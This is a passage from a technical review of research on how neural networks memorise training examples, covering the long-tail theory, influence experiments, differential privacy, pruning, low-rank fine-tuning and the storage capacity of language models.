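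To find out what the memorised images contribute, Feldman and Zhang removed them and trained new networks on the rest. On ImageNet, removing the 32 per cent with memorisation values of at least 0.3 reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen images reduced it by about 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing to accuracy.

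That explanation is incomplete. A random 32 per cent of the images contains about 32 per cent of the memorised ones. If only memorised images mattered and their effects added up, removing a random set would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points, but it lowered it by 2.6. Images with low memorisation values must therefore matter as a group. Leaving out one of 500 similar images changes almost nothing, but leaving out a third of them can make the network worse at recognising the rest. Memorised images contribute more than average, but the difference is only 0.8 points when about a third of the dataset is removed.

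### Training images that affect a single test image

More specifically, the theory predicts that many memorised training images each greatly improve accuracy on a particular test image. Most of these test images should depend on just one training image, since the network could otherwise have inferred that training image's label from the others.

Feldman and Zhang measured this through the influence of a training image on a test image, which is the change in accuracy on the test image when the training image is included in the training set. They estimated it from the models they had already trained, using the same subtraction as before. They selected the pairs in which both images had the same label, the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

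| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. MNIST had few pairs of training and test images linked in this way, which fits the minor role memorisation plays there.

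The CIFAR-100 pairs contain 964 different training images, less than 2 per cent of the training set. Feldman and Zhang removed them, trained 100 networks on the remaining images, and compared them with 100 networks trained on the full training set. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. In the conference version, where the figures differ slightly, Feldman and Zhang add that removing 11,000 random images has about the same effect.

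This is evidence against benign overfitting as a complete account of what networks memorise, because a harmlessly memorised label should have hardly any effect on new images. However, the other 17,000 or so memorised images had no detectable strong effect on any test image. For many of them, the test set may have contained no image from the same subpopulation. A subpopulation of frequency 1/50,000 has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000 images. In Feldman's Zipf example, the average frequency of a singleton's subpopulation is 0.47/n, so 18,099 singletons would have about 1,700 matching test images in total. The 1,015 pairs are fewer, but of the same order. The comparison is rough because some memorised images are not singletons and nobody knows whether CIFAR-100 follows Zipf's law.

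### Near-duplicates, thresholds and mislabelled images

The most serious objection is that, as Feldman and Zhang report, pairs with influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. They also report that such images are particularly common in CIFAR-100.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, measured how many test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have duplicates in the training set. They trained a network on the training images, used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 891 had a duplicate in CIFAR-100 and 286 in CIFAR-10. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot, with changes such as a shift in colour or position. A 110-layer network got 2.9 per cent of the duplicated CIFAR-100 test images wrong, compared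 with 26.1 per cent of the whole test set. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. The error rates of six network designs rose by an average of 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 on CIFAR-10.

The 891 duplicated test images cannot be the same group as the 888 affected ones, although the groups are close in size and 2.73 points is close to the 2.54 points that Feldman and Zhang lost by removing training images. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 get about 97 per cent of the duplicated images right and only 72 per cent of the affected ones. More than 80 per cent of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, and they describe the image pairs in this range as visually very similar but mostly not from the same series.

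Duplicates could still account for a substantial part of the benefit. If a fifth of the CIFAR-100 pairs had influences above 0.4, those pairs would account for at least a third of the loss on the affected images. A network that has memorised one photograph from a series will do better on the next one, as Feldman's theory predicts. But outside a benchmark, a new photograph rarely comes from the same series as a training photograph, so the experiment probably overstates the practical value of memorising. The overstatement is smaller on CIFAR-10. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, using a broader definition, and calculated that accuracy on the remaining images was only 0.6 points lower.

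The number of high-influence pairs also depends on the thresholds. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 for influence because it made the selection repeatable. When they ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 models each time, it selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 per cent of each set also appeared in the other. With that many models, random error is too small to raise a pair with no influence to 0.15, so the disagreements must come from pairs close to the threshold. Other network designs gave similar sets of memorised images and high-influence pairs, with larger differences between designs that differed more in accuracy. However, the threshold excludes smaller effects, so if five training images each raised accuracy on a test image by 0.05, none of them would count.

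Mislabelled images can have memorisation values as high as those of useful atypical images, as Feldman's theory predicts, so a high value alone does not show that an image helps. The influence estimates can show that an image helps, but only if it has a match in the test set.

### What removing examples can show

In all these comparisons, Feldman and Zhang kept the training procedure the same and changed the data. The results show that 964 images memorised by a standard network improve its accuracy on one benchmark by about 2.5 points, but not that every learner has to memorise those images to do as well. A network first trained on millions of other photographs might label the affected test images correctly without training on the 964.

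Removing an image from the training set prevents the network from memorising its label, but the network also loses anything the picture would have taught it about shapes and textures in general. To separate these effects, researchers have to keep the image in the training set and stop the network from memorising its label, which some regularisers are designed to do. The claim that any learner has higher error if it doesn't memorise comes from Feldman's theorem and depends on the theorem's assumptions about the data.

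### Three language tasks

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on text. Their tasks were judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting questions and answers into ten topics (Yahoo! Answers). They used DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained only its last two layers and the output layer on each task.

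Instead of retraining, they used an influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. If the extra weight is ε, the model's parameters shift by about −ε H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, ∇P, shows how much that probability rises:

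memorisation score = −∇P · H⁻¹∇L

The score needs only one trained model, but it measures the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, not of removing the example. Unlike a difference between two probabilities, it can exceed 1, and the highest scores were above 20. To check the score, Zheng and Jiang applied it to CIFAR-10 and found, like Feldman and Zhang, that removing the top-scoring images did more harm than removing random ones.

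Human annotators had also labelled individual phrases in SST-2, so Zheng and Jiang could measure how typical each sentence was. Negative sentences usually contain few positive phrases. Among the tenth of negative sentences with the highest memorisation scores, 35.8 per cent of phrases were positive, compared with 23.2 per cent for all negative sentences and 14.9 per cent for the tenth with the lowest scores. Positive sentences showed the reverse pattern. In the inference task, some of the most memorised examples depended on rare pairs of words. One required the model to infer that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano, but "keyboard" and "piano" occurred together only twice in the training data.

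Removing the 30 per cent of SST-2 sentences with the highest scores reduced test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 per cent. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. But the SST-2 test set has only 1,821 sentences, so the two reductions amount to about 26 and 13 sentences, averaged over five training runs. Zheng and Jiang did not look for pairs of similar training and test sentences, so they did not test the more specific prediction that memorising an example helps mainly with others that closely resemble it. DistilBERT had also been pretrained on other text, so it may have been able to infer labels that a model trained only on the 6,920 SST-2 training sentences would have had to memorise.

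### Larger models

Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation for only a few network designs. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, repeated the measurement for networks of many sizes, using 400 random subsets per size. On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation value rose as networks grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly as they grew to 110. Up to 20 layers, accuracy on images in the training subset rose faster than accuracy on images left out of it. Beyond 20 layers, the networks fitted nearly everything in the subset, but their accuracy on the left-out images kept improving. On ImageNet, none of the networks fitted all its training images, and average memorisation rose with size throughout.

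The averages hide opposite changes in individual images. In larger networks, more images had values close to 0 and more had values close to 1. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.1, Lukasik and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of CIFAR-100 images had much the same value at every network size. The value rose with size for 30 per cent, fell for 10 per cent, and rose and then fell for 19 per cent. The images whose values rose were often mislabelled or ambiguous, such as a picture labelled "sunflower" that also showed a bee. Images that a small network memorised and a large one did not were usually hard but correctly labelled. These scores are less precise than Feldman and Zhang's, since with 400 subsets the formula above guarantees a typical error of at most 0.11.

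If this pattern holds generally, memorisation is less useful in the largest networks than in small ones, because the largest networks can infer more of the valid labels and a larger share of what they memorise is noise. Lukasik and colleagues found something similar with distillation, in which a small network learns to match the outputs of a large one instead of the original labels. Distillation reduced memorisation and improved test accuracy. In one comparison, 97 per cent of the images that the small network memorised less after distillation were images whose memorisation values rise with network size. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, under which a learner has no reason to memorise a label it can tell is unreliable.

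Memorisation also depends on the task. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured memorisation values for images from the first 10. The values were higher when there were more classes. Kozal and colleagues suggest that a network with many classes to separate has to learn more general features, which fit unusual images less well. The values may also be higher because an unusual image has more classes to be mistaken for.

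*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) extends the comparison to networks that learn to represent images without labels. The CIFAR-10 images that these networks memorised most overlapped heavily with those that scored highest under Feldman's definition. This suggests that many images are hard to predict because the picture itself is unusual, not only because its label is.

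### Cheaper estimates

Even with random subsets, the method requires thousands of training runs. To reduce the computation, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and then trained 4,000 new last layers on random subsets. This was 720 times as fast as full retraining, but it found only 38 images with memorisation values of at least 0.25, instead of 18,099. It also found 457 high-influence pairs, but in most of them the two images did not look alike.

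Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. Those layers had trained on every image and already placed each memorised image near others of its class, so a new last layer could label it correctly without having seen it. But where memorisation happens may vary with the task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that in language classifiers, later layers contribute more to memorisation on tasks where the model generalises better.

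Other shortcuts use a single training run and look for signs that an example was hard to learn:

- Kozal and colleagues record the first training step after which the network always classifies the example correctly.
- Cumulative sample loss, described in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), is the average loss on the example over all passes through the data.
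- Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to the activity inside a trained network and record how much noise it takes before the network gives its original answer less than half the time. Memorised images need less noise.

Ren and colleagues found that their measure correlates strongly with Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation values on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses the same CIFAR-100 values to assess a geometric measure of how well the training set covers each image, and finds that well-covered images tend to have low memorisation values.

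Single-run measures are not interchangeable with memorisation values, even when the two are highly correlated. Lukasik and colleagues examined a measure based on the average probability that the network gives to the correct label during training. Earlier work had found that it tracked a quantity closely related to memorisation. But its distribution had one peak, while that of memorisation values had two, and it did not reproduce the way memorisation values change with network size. Single-run measures can help to find unusual images, but they do not compare a network that has seen an image with one that has not.

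### Networks trained on random labels

Random labels let researchers study how networks store labels separately from the question of whether storing them helps. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on three versions of CIFAR-10. The first had the true labels, the second had the real images with random labels, and the third had random pixels in place of the images. For each version, they trained 20 networks on identical data from different random starting weights and compared the networks' predictions.

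Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks put all their probability on different classes, their average prediction is split evenly between the two classes, and the disagreement is one bit. If each network instead splits its probability evenly between those two classes, the disagreement is zero.

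With true labels, the networks disagreed little on training or test images. With random labels, they disagreed for a while during training, but eventually gave nearly identical predictions on the training images. On test images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across different starting weights, a test image was equally likely to get any of the ten labels. On random pixels, the networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as they would if each picked a class at random.

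These results rule out the idea that each network memorises by giving a new image the label of the closest training image, using a measure of closeness that all the networks share. Networks with the same training data would then agree on new images. Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no built-in preferences when they memorise arbitrary labels, but their data do not fully support this, because the networks trained on real images with random labels disagreed less on test images than independent random choices would.

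The results are also compatible with the coupling that Feldman's theory needs. Coupling concerns new examples from the same subpopulation as a training example, such as the close matches that Feldman and Zhang found. Most CIFAR-10 test images have no such match in the training set, so networks can disagree about an average test image and still agree about one that closely resembles a memorised example.

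Attri and Guth did 240 further runs to measure how memorisation scales. They used the three versions of the data, five dataset sizes from 3,125 to 50,000 images, eight network widths, and two ways of setting the batch size (the number of images per training step) and the learning rate (the size of each step). Each run ended when the network had fitted every training label or passed through the data 100 times.

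The width needed to fit the data grew roughly as a power of the dataset size. With a fixed batch size, the exponent was about 0.4 for random labels, 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels, and 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels. Doubling the number of randomly labelled images therefore required a network about 1.3 times as wide, with about 1.7 times as many parameters, since the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. Parameters cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of labels indefinitely, because with ordinary weights the minimum number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of arbitrary labels. The smaller networks may have used their parameters less efficiently, or the limit of 100 passes may have affected the results.

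A larger dataset also reduced the number of times a network had to see each image. With a fixed batch size, the number of passes needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on n images closely followed

t₉₅ = a + b/n

where b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three versions of the data. Taking b as 75,000, the fitted curves give these figures:

| Training data | a | Passes with 3,125 images | Passes with 50,000 images |
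|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The fall is unsurprising for true labels, because each image helps the network learn the others. The fall for random labels shows that networks do not learn arbitrary labels independently of one another. Attri and Guth did not expect this and do not identify the cause.

Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations, an + b. The term b is then a fixed number of presentations, about 75,000, or roughly 700 training steps at a batch size of 108, and it is nearly the same whatever the data. One possible explanation is that a network needs that many steps to reach a state in which it can store labels efficiently, after which each image takes a constant number of presentations. In that case the images would share the initial steps, but each label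 would still take up its own space in the network.

The shared benefit was less reliable when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset. Random labels still took fewer passes with more data, but with random pixels the advantage disappeared for larger datasets, and runs with 12,500 or more inputs did not reach full accuracy within 100 passes. Because they ran each combination of settings only once, and training on random pixels was sometimes unstable, they offer the formula as a summary of their measurements, not a general law.

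## Experiments that restrict memorisation

Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from the training data. Other researchers have kept the data and made memorising harder by adding noise during training, deleting weights, training only a few of them, or penalising memorisation directly. The long-tail theory predicts that each method will reduce accuracy, most of all in groups with few or varied examples. A loss of accuracy alone doesn't confirm this prediction, because each method can also weaken what the network learns from common examples.

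Feldman calculated the predicted extra error for a learner whose memorisation values never exceed 0.5, on problems with ten labels and subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

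Suppose one training set combines the first two problems as two groups of people, and neither group's labels help predict the other's. The smaller group then loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger, although the same limit applies to both. If the set instead combines the first and third problems in equal numbers, the group with more subpopulations loses about twice as much as the other.

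### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one training example can change the distribution of trained models. Two numbers, ε and δ, set the strength of the guarantee. For any set of possible models, adding or removing one example can raise the probability that training returns a model in that set to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus δ. Practitioners keep δ very small, often one in a million, so the strength depends mostly on ε.

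This leads directly to a limit on label memorisation. Take the set of models that give example i its label. Let q be the probability that training returns such a model without example i, and p the probability with it. Then

p ≤ e^ε q + δ

and subtracting q from both sides gives

memorisation value = p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) q + δ

If ε = 1 and the learner has a 10 per cent chance of predicting an example's label without training on it, the memorisation value is at most 1.718 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17. After training on the example, the learner predicts the label correctly at most 27 per cent of the time. In the Zipf example with 50,000 points and ten labels, this limit adds at least 5.8 percentage points to the lowest possible error of 15.3 per cent.

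The guarantee also applies to the set of models that get the example wrong. If δ is negligible, this gives a second limit, (1 − e^−ε)(1 − q), which is smaller than the first when ε is large. The table shows the smaller of the two limits for q = 0.1.

| ε | Highest memorisation value | Highest chance of fitting the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 27% |
| 1.79 | 0.50 | 60% |
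| 3 | 0.86 | 96% |
| 8 | 0.90 | almost 100% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee allows the learner to memorise the label completely. The limit also weakens quickly when a subpopulation has several examples, because changing ℓ of them multiplies ε by ℓ. At ε = 1, the learner can fit the label of a subpopulation up to 74 per cent of the time with two examples and up to 96 per cent with three. The mathematical limit imposed by strong privacy therefore affects almost only the kinds of example that appear once or twice.

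### Accuracy under private training

At each training step, DP-SGD, the usual private training method, computes a separate gradient for every example. This gradient is the change in weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD then shortens any gradient above a fixed length, which is called clipping, and adds random noise.

Early networks trained with differential privacy were less accurate than those trained without it. Feldman quotes a 2017 comparison in which private networks reached 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 82.7 per cent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent for non-private networks.

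Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that private training reduced accuracy unevenly. They trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, and accuracy fell more on the darker-skinned faces. On photographs of plants and animals, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on most small ones. Reptiles were an exception, as both networks classified them well despite their small share of the data.

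To find the cause, they cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and kept all the other digits. An ordinary network recognised 97 per cent of the 8s in the test set and 99 per cent of the 2s. A network trained with differential privacy (ε = 6.23) recognised 77 per cent of the 8s and 98 per cent of the 2s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient was at least four times as long for 8s as for the common digits, so clipping shortens the gradients for 8s most. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93 per cent, so most of the loss appeared when they combined clipping with noise.

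This loss differs from the one in Feldman's theorem. The ordinary network's accuracy on new 8s shows that 500 examples are enough to infer the label of most 8s from the others. At ε = 6.23, the guarantee would also allow the network to memorise almost any label. Clipping and noise made it harder for the network to learn a common pattern that had few examples in the training set.

In another experiment, they trained networks to judge the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they marked 90 per cent of the tweets with an emoji that gave away both the sentiment and the group. Most of the labels could therefore be inferred, yet the private networks still lost much more accuracy on the smaller group.

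Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed DP-SGD mathematically for a small two-layer image network. One part of each artificial image contains a fixed signal for its class, and the other contains random variation whose statistical pattern also depends on the class. They measured memorisation by how closely the network's weights line up with the random part of a training image. Gradient clipping slows this alignment, and the added noise disrupts it. The noise also adds a term to their bound on the training loss, and this term does not shrink with longer training.

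They conclude that private training harms long-tailed examples more than others. But their theorem gives only upper limits on the two error rates, and a higher upper limit does not prove a higher error. Their definition of long-tailed examples also favours the network trained without privacy, because it selects examples whose random part lines up well with that network's weights. The random variation has a pattern shared by the whole class, so a network can learn it from many images, which it cannot do for the label of a singleton.

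Their tests on real images avoid some of these problems. They ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by how much each added to the variety within its class. Accuracy was almost the same on the most and least unusual images without private training, but clearly lower on the most unusual ones with private training at ε = 8. At that value the formal guarantee sets almost no limit on memorisation, so the drop in accuracy must come from how clipping and noise affect training.

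### Which images pruned networks get wrong

Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero, which makes the network smaller and faster. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy class by class. They also tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

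| Compression | Test accuracy | Classes with a significant change in relative accuracy (of 1,000) | Images whose most common prediction changed (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

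The differences in the first and fourth rows for compressed networks are little more than chance would produce. The significance test had a 5 per cent threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it even if compression had no effect. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changed accuracy, yet the most common prediction changed for about 2,000 images, presumably because the networks were almost evenly split on them. Both numbers were far higher with 90 per cent pruning. The classes that lost accuracy relative to the average lost more, on average, than the other affected classes gained.

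The images whose predictions changed were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. In one study, 85 participants judged that the label was wrong, or that the image did not contain enough information to determine it, for 20 per cent of these images and 9 per cent of the others. Of the affected images, 44 per cent required distinguishing between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

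These images resemble the atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled ones that Feldman and Zhang found networks memorise. But Hooker and colleagues studied test images, so they did not measure whether pruned networks had memorised fewer training images. Removing 90 per cent of the weights can also weaken the general features that separate two kinds of crab, even if the training set has hundreds of each. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Overall error barely changed, but a small set of images accounted for a disproportionate share of the error, which they raised as a fairness problem.

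### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to some weight matrices. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, where the rank r is small. The two matrices contain r(d + k) numbers, but r² of them are redundant because different pairs of matrices can have the same product, so the correction has r(d + k − r) independent numbers.

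Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that a rank-r correction to a weight matrix cannot fit every possible labelling of n examples once n exceeds the number of independent parameters in the correction. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, that number is 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. Steele's text experiments use the language model DistilBERT and adapt two matrices in each of its six layers, which gives about 147,000 independent parameters in total.

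The argument treats each example as one equation to satisfy. This suits exact numerical targets, but a class label only requires the right class to get the highest score, which is easier. Cover's linear classifier, for example, can fit almost two random labels per weight. Steele therefore offers the bound as a qualitative guide for classification. The bound also does not determine whether a correction can fit a particular labelling, especially one that mostly follows a pattern.

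Steele randomly changed some of the labels in AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. With the original labels, corrections of every rank from 2 to 64 reached over 99 per cent training accuracy. With many wrong labels, ranks 2 and 4 did not fit them all, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even with 40 per cent noise. The loss on correctly labelled examples fell before the networks fitted the wrong labels. Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so the results show the effect of rank but not whether LoRA resists noise better.

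A low rank also limits how well the model can learn the true pattern. Steele's formula for the best rank balances this loss against the harm from fitting noise, and it makes the best rank proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1))

where η is the share of wrong labels and α measures how quickly the true pattern becomes easy to approximate as rank rises. With α = 1, raising the noise from zero to 40 per cent lowers the best rank by only about 11 per cent. The theory therefore gives little reason to choose a much lower rank because of noise alone.

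Steele also used rank to find wrong labels, by training one correction of rank 4 and another of rank 16 and flagging examples that the rank-16 correction fitted much better. With 30 per cent of the AG News labels wrong, 91 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 71.5 per cent. In Feldman's theory, rare examples with correct labels also have to be memorised, so the method could flag them too. Deleting the flagged examples would then remove some useful ones.

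### Penalising memorisation directly

The methods described so far restrict memorisation as a side effect. Becker and colleagues penalise it directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give every training image a random label as well as its true one, and add a small output layer that learns to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Without a penalty, this layer eventually predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels correctly on ImageNet, although the rest of the network trained only on the true labels. The penalty pushes the network to change its features so that the extra layer cannot predict the random labels.

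With a strong enough penalty, the layer did no better than guessing. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5 per cent, but it stopped helping when training used smaller parts of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, even small penalties lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed the same. Two network designs gave the same result on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the difference came from the dataset.

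Becker and colleagues argue that if a dataset covers its classes well, discouraging memorisation leads the network to features that hold for the whole class. If coverage is thin, they argue, the few images in a class may share accidental features, and new images are better matched with individual training images. This agrees with Feldman's theory about thinly covered data. The gain on full ImageNet shows that ordinary training does not always memorise the right amount, although the baseline used little else to limit overfitting. Duplicates also explain part of the CIFAR-100 result, since the penalty did less harm when the duplicated test images were replaced.

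The penalty might have improved test accuracy through its other effects on training, and they tested for this more carefully than most. In a control experiment, they drew new random labels on every pass through the data, so no network could memorise the labels but the penalty still had its other effects. Test accuracy did not improve, which is evidence that the original gain came from storing less information about individual images.

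But when the penalty applied only to the last of the network's 12 layers, memorisation shifted to earlier layers, and the random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Penalising all 12 layers suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy. The gain on ImageNet therefore required the network to keep some image-specific information in its earlier layers.

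The most direct test of the long-tail prediction used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training images but the test set is unchanged. Under a penalty ten times as strong as the one that worked best on full ImageNet, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. Classes with more images sometimes improved.

Restricting memorisation thus harmed the rare classes, as predicted. But in a class with 70 images, a network could normally infer many of the labels from the other images, unless nearly every image came from a separate subpopulation. The penalty probably removed features shared by dozens of images as well as features found in only one, so the result overstates what the network loses by not memorising individual labels.

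### Regularisation that blocks noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues reported evidence that seems to contradict Feldman's theory. Well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout, made random data harder for networks to fit but did not reduce test accuracy on real data. Networks also learned simple patterns before they fitted noise. When the researchers trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits, only some images had a large effect on its loss, whereas with random data almost every example did. They concluded that networks do not simply memorise real data.

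Feldman replied that their regularised networks still memorised a great deal. Nearly all of them reached almost perfect training accuracy on true labels, but their test accuracy was at most 78 per cent. Because the generalisation gap equals average memorisation, the average memorisation value was about 0.2 or more. Two forms of regularisation, both of which corrupted the input images, did keep networks from fitting all the true labels. With these, the networks that fitted random labels less well also had lower test accuracy.

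The reply shows that a network can lose much of its ability to fit random labels and still memorise the labels of real images. Memorising random labels for a whole dataset takes far more storage than memorising the labels of its atypical images, so a moderate restriction may affect only the memorisation of random labels. The two exceptions are weaker evidence for the theory, because corrupting the input also makes common images harder to recognise.

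### Memorising alongside a misleading cue

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where memorisation does harm. Suppose 90 per cent of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90 per cent of the camels on sand, but in the test set each animal is equally likely to appear on either. If the background is easier to learn than the animal, the network learns the background first and classifies most training images correctly. The images it still gets wrong are the cows on sand and the camels on grass.

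If the images contain no details that identify them individually, the network can fit exceptions such as cows on sand only by learning what the animals look like, and it then does well on all test images. If they do contain such details, the network can memorise the exceptions one by one, so its training error falls to zero without it having to learn what the animals look like. Bayat and colleagues proved this for a linear model in the limit of very large datasets. A model that can memorise ends up labelling new images by their background, so it is right about half the time in the test set and almost always wrong about cows on sand.

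Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses the same comparison as Feldman's memorisation value. They train two networks on separate halves of the data and use each to predict the labels of the other half, so every prediction comes from a network that never trained on that example. The main training run gives more weight to examples that were predicted wrongly, which pushes the network towards features that explain them. The table compares the method with ordinary training. The worst group is the combination of label and cue with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds photographed on land.

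| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, memorisation-aware | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, memorisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 97.3 | 90.4 | 72.6 | 88.1 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 95.6 | 92.4 | 47.2 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4 | 79.4 | 67.9 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1 | 84.3 | 69.5 | 74.0 |

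Memorisation-aware training improves accuracy on rare groups, whereas privacy and pruning reduce it. But it works by changing how much each example counts, not by preventing memorisation. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group without measuring memorisation, came within 2.2 points of memorisation-aware training's worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. The gains may therefore come from the extra weight on neglected examples. The artificial cow-and-camel experiment is better evidence that memorisation itself does harm, because it changes only whether the network can tell individual images apart.

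This result does not contradict Feldman's theorem, which assumes that the training and test data come from the same source. If 90 per cent of the test cows also stood on grass, using the background would cause far fewer errors. A learner can also infer the label of a cow on sand from the animal itself, so a network that memorises the label has missed an available pattern. For a singleton from Feldman's long tail, the other examples contain no such pattern, so a learner that does not memorise its label has nothing better to learn.

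## Storing random strings and invented facts in language models

A network trained on photographs learns general features as well as individual labels, so its accuracy does not show how much it has stored. To measure storage alone, researchers train models on data that cannot be inferred from general patterns. They mostly use language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. If the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them.

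### Bits saved on random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues built training strings by drawing each token independently and uniformly from a fixed vocabulary. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a string of 64 tokens takes 704 bits.

A trained model can be used to encode the strings it has seen. A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, and the length of the string is the sum over its tokens. The number of bits the model has memorised about the string is 704 minus this length. For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits for the string and has memorised 640. The model cannot save all 704 bits, because the code must still identify which stored string is coming. With 5,000 stored strings this takes about 12 bits, so the model can save at most about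 692 bits on each.

Morris and colleagues trained models of each size on larger and larger sets of random strings. While the set is small, the model stores all of it, so the total number of bits stored grows with the data. Beyond a certain point the total stops growing, and they use this plateau as their estimate of the model's capacity. Capacity rises in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. A model with one million parameters therefore levels off at about 3.6 million bits, or roughly 5,000 strings. If it trains on 10,000 strings, it still stores about 3.6 million bits in total, or about 360 per string. Across all their experiments, they trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

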